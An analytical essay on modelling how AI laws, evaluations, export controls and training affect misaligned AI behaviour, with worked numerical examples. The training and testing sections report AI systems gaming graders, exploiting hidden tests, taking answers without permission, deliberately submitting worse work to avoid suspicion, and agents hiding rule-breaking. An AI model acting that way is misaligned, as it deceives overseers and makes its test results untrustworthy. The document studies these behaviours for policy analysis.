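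A state could learn more by choosing at random which filings to verify in depth. Ten companies filing every quarter for three years would produce 120 filings. If inspectors examined a random half of them closely, the state could compare how much testing companies did after a close examination and after a light one. This would measure the effect of the examination, but not any improvement companies make because any filing might be chosen, since that possibility applies equally to both groups.

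There is also a case for judging SB 53 by how well it produces evidence for later policy, which it is meant to do. Singer and colleagues see it as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law could produce good evidence without any immediate effect on testing, but its benefit would then depend on laws that nobody has written yet, and a diagram should not credit SB 53 with those laws' effects on misalignment.

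### Outside evaluators

Developers may also let outsiders test their models, which helps with verification and might change practice. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The rate of cheating was the highest METR had detected in any public model with that test setup.

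This is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults, but not yet that outside evaluation makes models safer. That depends on what the developer did with the findings and what it would have done without them. Developers could deposit their release plans with a regulator before the evaluators report. Comparing these plans with the eventual releases would show how often findings changed the decision. Developers might deposit careless plans to look responsive later, so the regulator would also need to see their own test results from before the report.

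Evaluators can find more when they have closer access to a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on the study by Højmark and colleagues and used versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They could not have done this with the released product alone. Apollo Research has since announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI. But while access is voluntary, the developer can end it, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful.

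Who can edit the report also matters. Suppose evaluators find 20 serious faults in each of two years. The developer removes four from the first published report and 12 from the second because they reveal confidential details. The public sees a fall from 16 to eight, although evaluators found the same number both years. The redactions may be justified, since a description of an unrepaired fault can help an attacker, but the published counts can't be used to measure progress unless an independent party publishes how many findings the developer removed.

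The effect of redaction on safety is less obvious. The developer's engineers still read the full report, so they can fix faults they didn't know about. But redaction weakens pressure from customers, journalists and regulators. This does little harm if developers mostly leave faults in place because they haven't found them. It could do more if developers know about the faults and leave them because repairs would delay a release, since publicity may then be evaluators' main contribution.

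People disagree about how much of this work companies should do themselves. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that firms lack independence, which is an especially serious problem for monitoring. It also cites scholars who think that developers have to manage the risks because governments lack the expertise and resources. Both views may be right, and an evaluator with its own staff and a legal right of access would partly address both concerns, though it would still need to hire from the same small group of experts.

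### Export controls and computing power

Export controls affect developers by limiting what they can buy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Compliance is fairly easy to define, because a shipment either takes place or doesn't, although smuggled shipments are missing from the statistics. It is much harder to estimate how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the controls.

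Comparing the largest data centres in the two countries doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused. Suppose the largest American site has 100 units of computing capacity and the largest Chinese site has 10, but the Chinese site would have had 40 without the controls. The controls then account for 30 of the 90 missing units, or a third of the gap. But the American site is ten times as large as the Chinese one and would have been 2.5 times as large without the controls, so they also account for a factor of four, or 60 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Someone who wanted the controls to look effective could choose the second figure, and both figures depend on the 40, which nobody can observe.

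An analyst would have to estimate that 40 from factors such as earlier chip orders, investment plans, electricity supply and the output of Chinese chipmakers. That output also depends on the controls. Restrictions on equipment reduce what Chinese chipmakers can produce, while losing American suppliers gives Chinese buyers a reason to buy domestic chips. Holding domestic output fixed would therefore remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

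The controls may widen the gap by raising the American figure as well as lowering the Chinese one, because chips that a manufacturer can't sell in China are available to American buyers. The largest site is also a poor guide to a country's total, since a country could spread the same number of chips over many smaller sites.

Even a perfect estimate of how export controls affect computing power wouldn't show whether they increase or reduce misalignment. Developers with fewer chips may train less capable models, which can do less damage when they misbehave. These developers also have fewer chips for safety tests. If their government responds to the shortage by pressing them to catch up, the controls raise competitive pressure (C), which in the small example reduces testing and also worsens behaviour directly. A diagram with one arrow from export controls to misalignment would need a sign on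 that arrow, and it isn't clear from the evidence whether the sign should be positive or negative.

### Experiments that change training

Researchers have much better evidence on how training affects a model than on how a law affects developers' practice. They can copy the model, train the copies differently and compare them, so they don't need to find two similar countries, as they would to study a law.

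Højmark and colleagues use this method to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one, so developers can't tell which they have by watching it work.

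Reward-seeking is different from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score by unintended means. Meinke (2026) separates the two with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program in a boat game that spins in place to collect points is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a reward. A model that considers cheating on a software test, works out that a grader would probably catch it, and then solves the task properly is reward-seeking without hacking. The second case matters more for a testing law because the model would pass the test.

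To expose the difference, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of artificial documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

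The documents have to say that the two authorities want opposite things. In an earlier version of the experiment, each model learned about only one authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional European law favoured a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Likewise, a model that follows what it has read about the grader might be trying to please its users, unless it has also read that the users want the opposite.

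Højmark and colleagues applied the method to two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early in training and one from late in training. Neither had received safety training. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
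| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their coding experiments, they measured the difference on a scale that still works when rates are close to 0 or 100 percent:

gap = logit(rate if the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate if the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)] and the other authority always takes the opposite side. On this scale the gaps in the table are about 0.7 and 4.2. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in favour of the grader also tended to rise during training. The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

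The difference within each row is the effect of an intervention, because the researchers chose which documents each copy read. The intervention was imperfect, because on the early checkpoint both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, and its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

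The comparison between the rows is weaker evidence. The researchers compared stages of one o3 training run, rather than several copies trained for different lengths of time, and other things may have changed between stages, such as the mix of tasks or the model's general ability. Each stage contains a proper experiment, but the claim that more reinforcement learning causes more reward-seeking rests on something close to a before-and-after comparison.

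In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the study on a small scale during a training course and did not find the effect. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 went through a different training run, so both results may be correct. Still, a diagram shouldn't show an arrow from reinforcement learning to reward-seeking as holding for every model.

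Højmark and colleagues also tested the effect of training by comparing gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards whatever the grader was said to prefer was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. This supports an arrow from rewarding cheating to reward-seeking, at least in that model. A developer that leaves exploitable flaws in its graders may therefore be teaching a model to seek reward in general, as well as to exploit those particular flaws.

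Reward-seeking might spread because it works on every kind of task. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, a habit that suits the task can be rewarded in all 1,000 rounds, and so can reasoning about the grader. If the rounds cover 100 kinds of task instead, a habit that suits only one kind is rewarded in about ten rounds, while reasoning about the grader can still be rewarded in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* develops this hypothesis with a simple mathematical model, in which even a strategy that is very unlikely at the start can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

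Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines and models, which is more testing than most arguments about how traits spread have received. To test the prediction directly for reward-seeking, researchers could train copies of one model with equal computing power, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy.

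Other experiments show that training can remove faults that researchers know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten such faults, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. AI agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and used the scores to improve the next attempt. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip. For each benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

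share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect score, would have closed 75 percent of the gap. The agents worked with three to five benchmarks for each fault, and Chen and colleagues combined the results using a geometric mean. Shares of 0.75, 0.75 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to help on every benchmark to get any credit. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

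They then checked the results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For all ten faults, the method that scored best during development also beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

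This strongly supports the arrow from testing to repaired faults (T → F) for faults that somebody can already measure. Repairs are also becoming cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. If repairs are this cheap, the limiting factor may soon be which faults developers test for, and a law that only required more hours of testing would not address that.

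Chen and colleagues found that training against several benchmarks works better than training against one, while van der Weij and colleagues predict that varied training favours reward-seeking. Both could be true, because a reward-seeking model would also tend to do well on a hidden benchmark by recognising it as a test and working out what the grader rewards. The small models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments may not be capable of much of this, but larger ones might be. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to the repaired models would help to settle whether they are reward-seeking.

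None of these experiments shows that a law would make developers train their models differently, because the researchers set the training directly and a legislature can only set the law. Experts can rate how likely developers are to respond to a law, but their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. There is less evidence about how laws affect developers mostly because there are fewer chances to observe it. California passed SB 53 only once, whereas Højmark and colleagues could run about 300 attempts for each figure in the table above.

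### From a repaired model to less harm

A model that does better in tests may still cause harm once people use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay distinguishes hazards, which might lead to harm, from harms that have occurred. It argues that current AI rules encourage each company to reduce the hazards in its own component, usually the model, and that this may not reduce overall harm. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and test this with short questions, but long conversations can weaken the training's effect.

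The essay compares this with New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The levees failed, nearly 1,400 people died, and the government built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The comparison supports the conclusion that repairing one component doesn't remove the other causes. It doesn't show that the levees were the wrong thing to repair, and supporters of rules for models can reply that one repair by a developer reaches everyone who uses the model.

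Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If a developer counts a fault as fixed when the model stops showing it in tests, the share of faults fixed (F) can rise while behaviour outside the tests stays the same.

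Developers could test this link by giving the repaired version to a random half of users, leaving the others with the existing version for a few weeks, and comparing incidents per million tasks. Software companies routinely run similar trials on design changes. The method would work for common faults, such as deleting files without permission, but not for disasters, because neither group is likely to have one during the trial and it would be wrong to continue until one happened.

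The result would also depend on whether one counts incidents per task or in total. Suppose a model takes ten harmful actions per million tasks and people give it 100 million tasks a year, which makes 1,000 harmful actions. Repairs then cut the rate to five per million. If customers trust the repaired model enough to give it 300 million tasks a year, the total rises to 1,500. The same repairs would then have a negative arrow to the rate and a positive arrow to the total. The extra tasks may well be worth having, but someone who wants fewer incidents overall has to count the total.

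### Substitution, box-ticking and relocation

A link can also weaken or change sign when developers adapt to the rule, for example by replacing something it covers with something it doesn't. After the American export controls of 2022, Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits. Until the United States tightened the limits a year later, exporters could comply fully and still supply a good deal of computing power.

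Developers could respond to thresholds for AI models in the same way. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer could stay just below that threshold and improve the model in other ways, such as by letting it compute for longer on each question. The Act makes this less attractive because a model can also be classed as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. A rule that applies only before release leaves another gap, since a developer can use an unreleased model heavily inside the company, where it may still do damage.

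A firm that treats compliance as box-ticking can meet a law's requirements without changing its practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay draws on work by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that firms fit new duties into their existing routines and may filter out the information about risk that the regulator wanted. Box-ticking can also cause a law to reduce testing. If a safety team with 1,000 hours a month has to spend 300 of them on filings, it has only 700 left for tests, unless its employer hires more people.

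The experiments by Chen and colleagues show what box-ticking might look like in technical work and how to detect it. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs by their AI agents and excluded the 2.4 percent that involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or concealed that they had broken a rule. A developer that must pass a legally required test faces similar temptations, with more money at stake.

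A regulator could apply the same remedy by keeping some of its tests secret. If a developer's failure rate fell by 30 percentage points on the published tests but by only five on the secret ones, most of that 30-point improvement would have come from preparing for the published tests. The regulator would have to change the secret tests regularly, because developers would learn about them from the results.

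More testing could even make behaviour worse. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some risk management measures can themselves create risk. If a developer trains a model against every fault it finds in testing, the model may learn to recognise tests, and the developer may then trust it with more dangerous work because it tested well. The harm would come from combining misleading results with greater trust, so keeping some tests out of training and limiting what a newly released model may do would both reduce it.

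If developers relocate in response to a law, the law can appear to work at home while increasing harm worldwide. Suppose a country has ten developers, each responsible for ten incidents a year. A law reduces this to six for each developer that stays, but each one that moves to a country with weaker supervision causes 20 a year.

| Developers that leave | Incidents from those that stay | Incidents from those that leave | Total |
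|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| 4 | 36 | 80 | 116 |

The total was 100 before the law, so the law does more harm than good once three developers leave. The figures for domestic developers look better with every departure. Whether developers would move depends largely on whether the law applies where they work or where they sell. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, so a developer can't escape them by moving its engineers abroad. It would have to give up its European customers, which would hurt most large developers much more than moving offices.

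## Feedback loops, delays and policies that respond to risk

Laws and developers' behaviour affect each other. A serious incident may lead a parliament to pass a testing law, so misaligned behaviour (M) affects the law (L) as well as the other way round. Developers also lobby, sometimes in favour of restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that several heads of American AI firms came out in favour of slowing development in September 2026, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms. Progress in AI also changes what regulators can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that giving models more compute after training may make training-compute thresholds like the EU's less effective. Governance is therefore rarely a root factor in a diagram that covers more than a few months.

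The Longterm Wiki's drawing rules require an author who finds a loop to delete an arrow and mention the feedback in a note. This keeps the diagram readable, but the note doesn't show whether the feedback strengthens or weakens the original effect, how large it is, or how long it takes.

### Loop gain

Suppose a new investor pushes developer A to work 10 percent faster. Its rival B matches the increase in full, and A responds to B's increase with half as much again. A has now gained 10 + 5 points, B matches the extra 5, A adds 2.5, and so on. The loop gain g is the product of the responses around the loop, here 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the long-run effect is

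one-pass effect × (1 + g + g² + …) = one-pass effect / (1 − g)

Both developers end up 20 percent faster, twice the original push.

The law and misaligned behaviour form a loop with the opposite sign. Suppose more capable systems would cause nine extra incidents a year if the law did not change. Legislators tighten the testing rules by one unit for each extra incident, and each unit prevents half an incident. Then g = −0.5, and the increase settles at 9 / 1.5 = 6 incidents a year. The long-run effect would be three times as large with g = 0.5, and readers could not tell the two cases apart from a note that "there is also some feedback".

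Sometimes the loop has little effect. With the path coefficients assumed earlier for the small example, the law's total effect on misaligned behaviour is −0.12. If an arrow back from M to L had a coefficient of 0.5, g would be −0.06, and ignoring the loop would overstate the long-run effect of a shock to M by only 6 percent. Deleting the arrow would be reasonable here, but that judgement requires an estimate of g.

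The formula works only if g lies between −1 and 1. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that the equations for a two-way pair have a unique solution whenever g isn't exactly 1, but that step-by-step adjustment reaches it only if the size of g is below 1. With g = 2, the formula would turn A's 10 percent push into a 10 percent slowdown, but the race would actually keep accelerating until the developers ran out of chips, money or staff.

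Adding competitors can have the same result. Suppose each developer speeds up by 40 percent of each rival's increase, and all of them get an initial push of 10 percent. Two developers settle at 10 / 0.6, or about 17 percent faster, and three at 10 / 0.2, or 50 percent faster. With four, each developer's responses to its three rivals add up to 1.2 times a single rival's increase, so the race never settles. This assumes that developers respond to each rival separately. If they watch only the leader, a fourth competitor may change nothing.

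The loop also amplifies the effect of a tax but not that of a fixed speed limit. A tax that would slow A by 10 percent if B's speed stayed the same slows both developers by 20 percent once they have responded to each other. A speed limit that holds A exactly 10 percent lower is the surgery described earlier. It cuts the loop because A can no longer respond to B, so B slows by only 10 percent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played competing companies in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were more likely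 to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. When the race was level and the player had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

This result came from exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading it as a causal effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. The result makes a positive g more plausible for AI developers but does not provide a value for it.

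### Drawing the loop

The simplest way to keep a diagram acyclic is to give each factor a separate node for each date. *Causal Diagrams* gives the pattern Y₀ → A₁ → Y₂, where an early outcome affects an action that affects a later outcome. In the small example, misaligned behaviour in 2027 affects the law in 2028, which affects misaligned behaviour from 2028 on. No factor affects its own past, so every rule for acyclic graphs still applies.

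The diagram gets much bigger, though. The small example has six arrows within a year. We would add one from misaligned behaviour to the next year's law, and one from each of the five factors to its own value a year later. A ten-year diagram then has 50 nodes and 114 arrows. Analysts usually limit the number of parameters by assuming that the links are the same in every period, as *Longitudinal symptomatic interactions in long-standing schizophrenia* does for psychiatric symptoms measured every six months. That assumption reduces the parameters to 12 coefficients, but it is doubtful for AI, since a testing rule that works on this year's systems may not work on next year's.

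If the factors are yes-or-no and can interact in any way, the original example needs 13 probabilities. The version with dates needs 43, with 13 for the first year and 30 for how each later year depends on the one before. Jackson and colleagues mention the further difficulty that parameters may be correlated. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent.

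A causal loop diagram has one node per factor, and its arrows can form loops. In the notation that the Open University teaches, an arrow is marked "s" if its two factors move in the same direction and "o" if they move in opposite directions. A reinforcing loop, marked R, amplifies a change, and a balancing loop, marked B, counteracts it. A double line across an arrow marks a delay. The loop L → T → F → M → L is balancing because it has one "o" arrow, which represents repairs reducing misaligned behaviour.

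The Open University's tutorial calls any loop with both kinds of arrow balancing, which is sometimes wrong. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of "o" arrows and reinforcing if it has an even number. Suppose a strict law reduces developers' profits (o), lower profits mean less lobbying (s), and lobbying weakens the law (o). This loop has both kinds of arrow but is reinforcing, because the weaker the law, the more money its opponents have to weaken it further. If a strict law instead provoked more lobbying, the loop would be balancing. Two people could easily disagree about which effect a strict law has, and they have to specify one when they label the arrows. When a diagram contains both kinds of loop, the notation doesn't show which one dominates.

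A system dynamics model answers that question with equations for how fast each factor changes. An agent-based model simulates individual developers, regulators and others, each following its own rules. The table shows roughly what each method needs for the small example once misaligned behaviour can affect the law.

| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Diagram with the loop in a note | 6 arrow strengths |
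| Causal loop diagram | 7 signs |
| Yearly copies, same links every year | 12 arrow strengths |
| System dynamics | 7 arrow strengths, 5 starting levels and 5 adjustment times |
| Agent-based model with five developers | 20 responses of one developer to another, plus rules for testing, lobbying and legislating |
| Yearly copies over ten years, links free to change | 114 arrow strengths |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) is a large simulation of AI companies that divide their budgets between research, safety and products, and of a technology press whose mood can be optimistic, sceptical or in crisis. It still leaves out a lot, including, as the paper acknowledges, companies that sell several models at once and faults that internal testers find but never disclose. Leaving out undisclosed faults would matter a great deal in a model of testing laws.

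More detail doesn't guarantee better predictions either. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used language models to forecast the fate of AI policies, using data on 1,260 of them. Splitting the reasoning among models that played different interest groups gave worse forecasts than putting everything into one prompt. Simulated groups may still help an analyst think of reactions missing from a diagram.

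### Two models of AI competition

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that there have been few attempts to quantify how AI development and regulation affect each other. One recent example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader's speed depends on its research compute and on how capable its models already are. Better models speed up research, which forms a reinforcing loop. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, and this learning closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. That loop is balancing, because the follower learns less as it catches up. In the model, a leader that stopped completely would therefore stay ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead.

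Each country also has a monthly risk of catastrophe, which rises with capability and the speed of progress and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Gan compares rules that the leader might impose on its own developers.

| Rule in the leading country | Risk from the leader alone | Global risk with the follower racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Limit on the monthly risk | 65% | 97% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 68% | 87% |

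Both rules raise global risk even though they make the leader safer. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when systems are most capable, and the follower, whose own development is unrestrained, can then catch up. Fixing the leader's compute at 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety research spreads the delay over the whole period and gives a global risk of 41 percent. A diagram that left out the follower would have the wrong sign on the arrow from a risk limit to catastrophe.

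The percentages deserve little weight. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, and the 75 percent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. The results also depend on when the danger ends. A 24-month pause by both countries gives a global risk of 7 percent if the danger ends for everyone when one country reaches the final level of capability, but 79 percent if each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

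Gan's follower races whatever the leader's domestic rules are. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms respond to each other at every moment. Safety advances at a steady speed s, as a share of the firms' maximum speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it, and λ a summary of the disaster risk from racing. The result depends on two cut-offs:

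- If λ is below (1 − s)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, both racing and a safe pace are possible equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − s)α, the safe pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

With s = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where λ is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down. The risk and the profits are the same in both cases and only the rival's expected response differs, so no single strength for the arrow from competition to testing could describe both outcomes. In this model, a policy could end a race just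 by convincing each firm that the other would hold back.

### When danger prompts regulation

If countries regulate because they have had incidents, regulation will tend to appear where AI is most dangerous. Suppose that, without a testing law, 50 countries would each have 20 incidents a year and another 50 would each have five. The law prevents 30 percent of incidents wherever it is passed, but the more dangerous countries are much more likely to pass it.

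| Type of country | Countries with the law | Incidents in each | Countries without the law | Incidents in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Safer | 10 | 3.5 | 40 | 5 |
| All | 50 | 11.9 on average | 50 | 8 on average |

Countries with the law have almost 50 percent more incidents, although the law helps every country that passes it. The same problem arises in medicine when sicker patients get stronger treatment. In the earlier example, by contrast, competitive pressure made the law look better than it was. If both biases are present and an analyst doesn't know which is larger, they can't tell the direction of the total error.

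Ordinary regression has the same problem when the law and incidents form a loop. Take the earlier case in which each unit of regulation prevents half an incident and each incident adds one unit of regulation. If other influences on the two are independent and equally variable, a regression of incidents on regulation gives a slope of

(−0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = +0.25

so regulation seems to cause incidents. A very responsive regulator could be just as hard to evaluate. If it tightened its tests exactly as fast as systems became more dangerous, incidents would stay level while testing rose, and the tests would seem to do nothing.

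If dangerous countries regulate more only because of their earlier incidents, an analyst who knows the dates of incidents and votes can compare countries that had the same number of incidents before the vote. In the table, this comparison recovers the 30 percent reduction for both types of country.

Estimating the effect of laws gets harder when countries legislate more than once. Suppose a 2027 law affects incidents in 2028, which affect whether the country passes a stricter law in 2029. To estimate the combined effect of the two laws on incidents in 2030, an analyst has to account for the 2028 incidents, because they influenced the second law. But holding them fixed in a regression removes part of the first law's effect. *Guidance on the use of complex systems models for economic evaluations* recommends techniques called g-methods for this situation. In one of them, the analyst estimates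 how each year depends on the years before it, then simulates the sequence with the laws set to chosen values. This still requires data on everything that influenced both the laws and the incidents.

*Towards a causal understanding of bidirectional effects in ecology and evolution* (Walmsley, Arif and Whitehead, 2025) also suggests using instruments, which can separate the two directions of causation without repeated measurements. An election held on a fixed date might serve as an instrument, but not if developers delayed risky releases until after the vote.

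### Delays

Delays can make a helpful policy look erratic. In the earlier example of nine extra incidents a year, we can now assume that each year's rules respond to the previous year's incidents.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra incidents | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6 |

Comparing the first two years would suggest that regulation had halved the problem, but comparing the next two would show that the problem had grown by 50 percent. If legislators reacted more strongly, so that g was −1.2, the swings would get larger every year. The formula would still give a long-run level, but the system would never reach it. Cyclic causal models share this limitation. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) explains that they describe where a system with feedback settles, but not how it gets there.

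A law may also take effect after the systems it was written for have been replaced. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that several federal measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since GPT-5.1 was a small update and the 664-day measure concerned a research programme on floods. But the full delay is longer than the time from proposal to enactment, because someone has to notice the problem first and inspectors have to start work afterwards.

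Suppose a law would prevent 40 percent of incidents with the models it was written for, and that this percentage halves with each new generation of models. If a generation lasts eight months and the law takes two years to come into force, it will prevent only 5 percent of incidents when it does. The arrow from L to M then needs a date as well as a strength. How quickly a law loses its effect depends on how it is written. A duty to test for dangerous behaviour should stay effective longer than a list of particular tests.

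Governments could also write rules that adjust automatically to risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety buffers that tighten when AI capabilities surge and relax when progress slows. The buffers are modelled on the international rules that make banks hold more capital during credit booms. This design creates a balancing loop without requiring a new law for each adjustment. It depends on a timely public measure of capability, which developers could distort by not releasing their best models.

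Secrecy of this kind also makes voluntary restraint harder. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's progress only when an AI system is deployed. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before they see this progress is short enough. Otherwise, a firm can race secretly and build a lasting lead before its rival notices.

The time available to respond can shrink even when nothing visible changes. Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop capability research but keep adding computing power. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it cheats after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7 months, because it has more computing power by then. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year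 later. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worth keeping for 18.9 months if a country can restart its research as soon as it detects cheating. A two-month delay in restarting cuts that to 10.9 months.

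## How reliable judgements of arrow strength are

Most of the numbers that a diagram of AI governance needs have to come from judgement, because nobody has measured them. Judges may agree with each other, be consistent when asked again, or be accurate, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose three experts say that the testing law in the small example would add 40 hours of testing per system, and give the same answer a month later. If the law adds only 10 hours, they are all wrong despite being consistent and agreeing with each other. Three other experts who answer 2, 10 and 20 hours disagree widely, but their average is close to the truth. Most studies of causal judgement measure agreement or consistency, because measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer.

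Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. If all errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n judges is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about 4.8 independent experts, and no panel of any size is worth more than five. People who work on AI governance read the same papers and attend the same workshops, so a correlation of that size would not be surprising.

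### Whether people draw the same arrows

At a conference in 2013, Johnson, Ralph and colleagues asked 60 software engineering researchers to lay out cards showing what makes a software project succeed (*Consensus in Software Engineering*, 2018). Each researcher picked about ten of 28 factors, such as developer skill and software complexity, joined them with arrows, and gave each arrow a strength from −3 to +3. Only one arrow, from team quality to success, appeared in at least half of the maps, and 52 percent of the researchers drew it. The next most common arrows, from developer skill to team quality and from the quality of the software's structure to success, each appeared in 38 percent.

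These figures understate how much the participants agreed. In the study, 38 percent connected developer skill to team quality, which is well above chance, since someone who picked ten cards at random would hold both factors only 12 percent of the time. A missing arrow may mean only that a factor did not make a participant's top ten. People who agree about the world can also draw different arrows. For example, 25 percent connected developer skill straight to success, which also expresses the view that skill matters. When comparing two diagrams of AI governance, it is therefore better to compare the total effect each implies for a given law than to count the arrows they share.

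There was still a lot of real disagreement. Johnson and colleagues' cluster analysis sorted 39 of the maps into three groups and left the other 21 ungrouped. The groups didn't match any known dispute in the field, such as the one over agile methods versus detailed advance planning, so knowing a researcher's camp would not have helped much in predicting their map. It would be surprising if experts on AI governance agreed more, because they have only a handful of recent laws to learn from, while software engineers had decades of finished projects.

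*Belief Miner* (Salim, Hoque and Mueller, 2024) compared lay people with experts. In its first study, 94 crowd workers drew small causal networks about climate change, choosing from 34 statements such as "increasing CO2". Five experts, including two of the study's authors, drew networks separately and then met to agree on a score from 0 to 3 for every possible arrow. The correlation between an arrow's score and the number of votes it got from the crowd was 0.4. This measures how far lay people agree with experts, not how far experts agree with each other.

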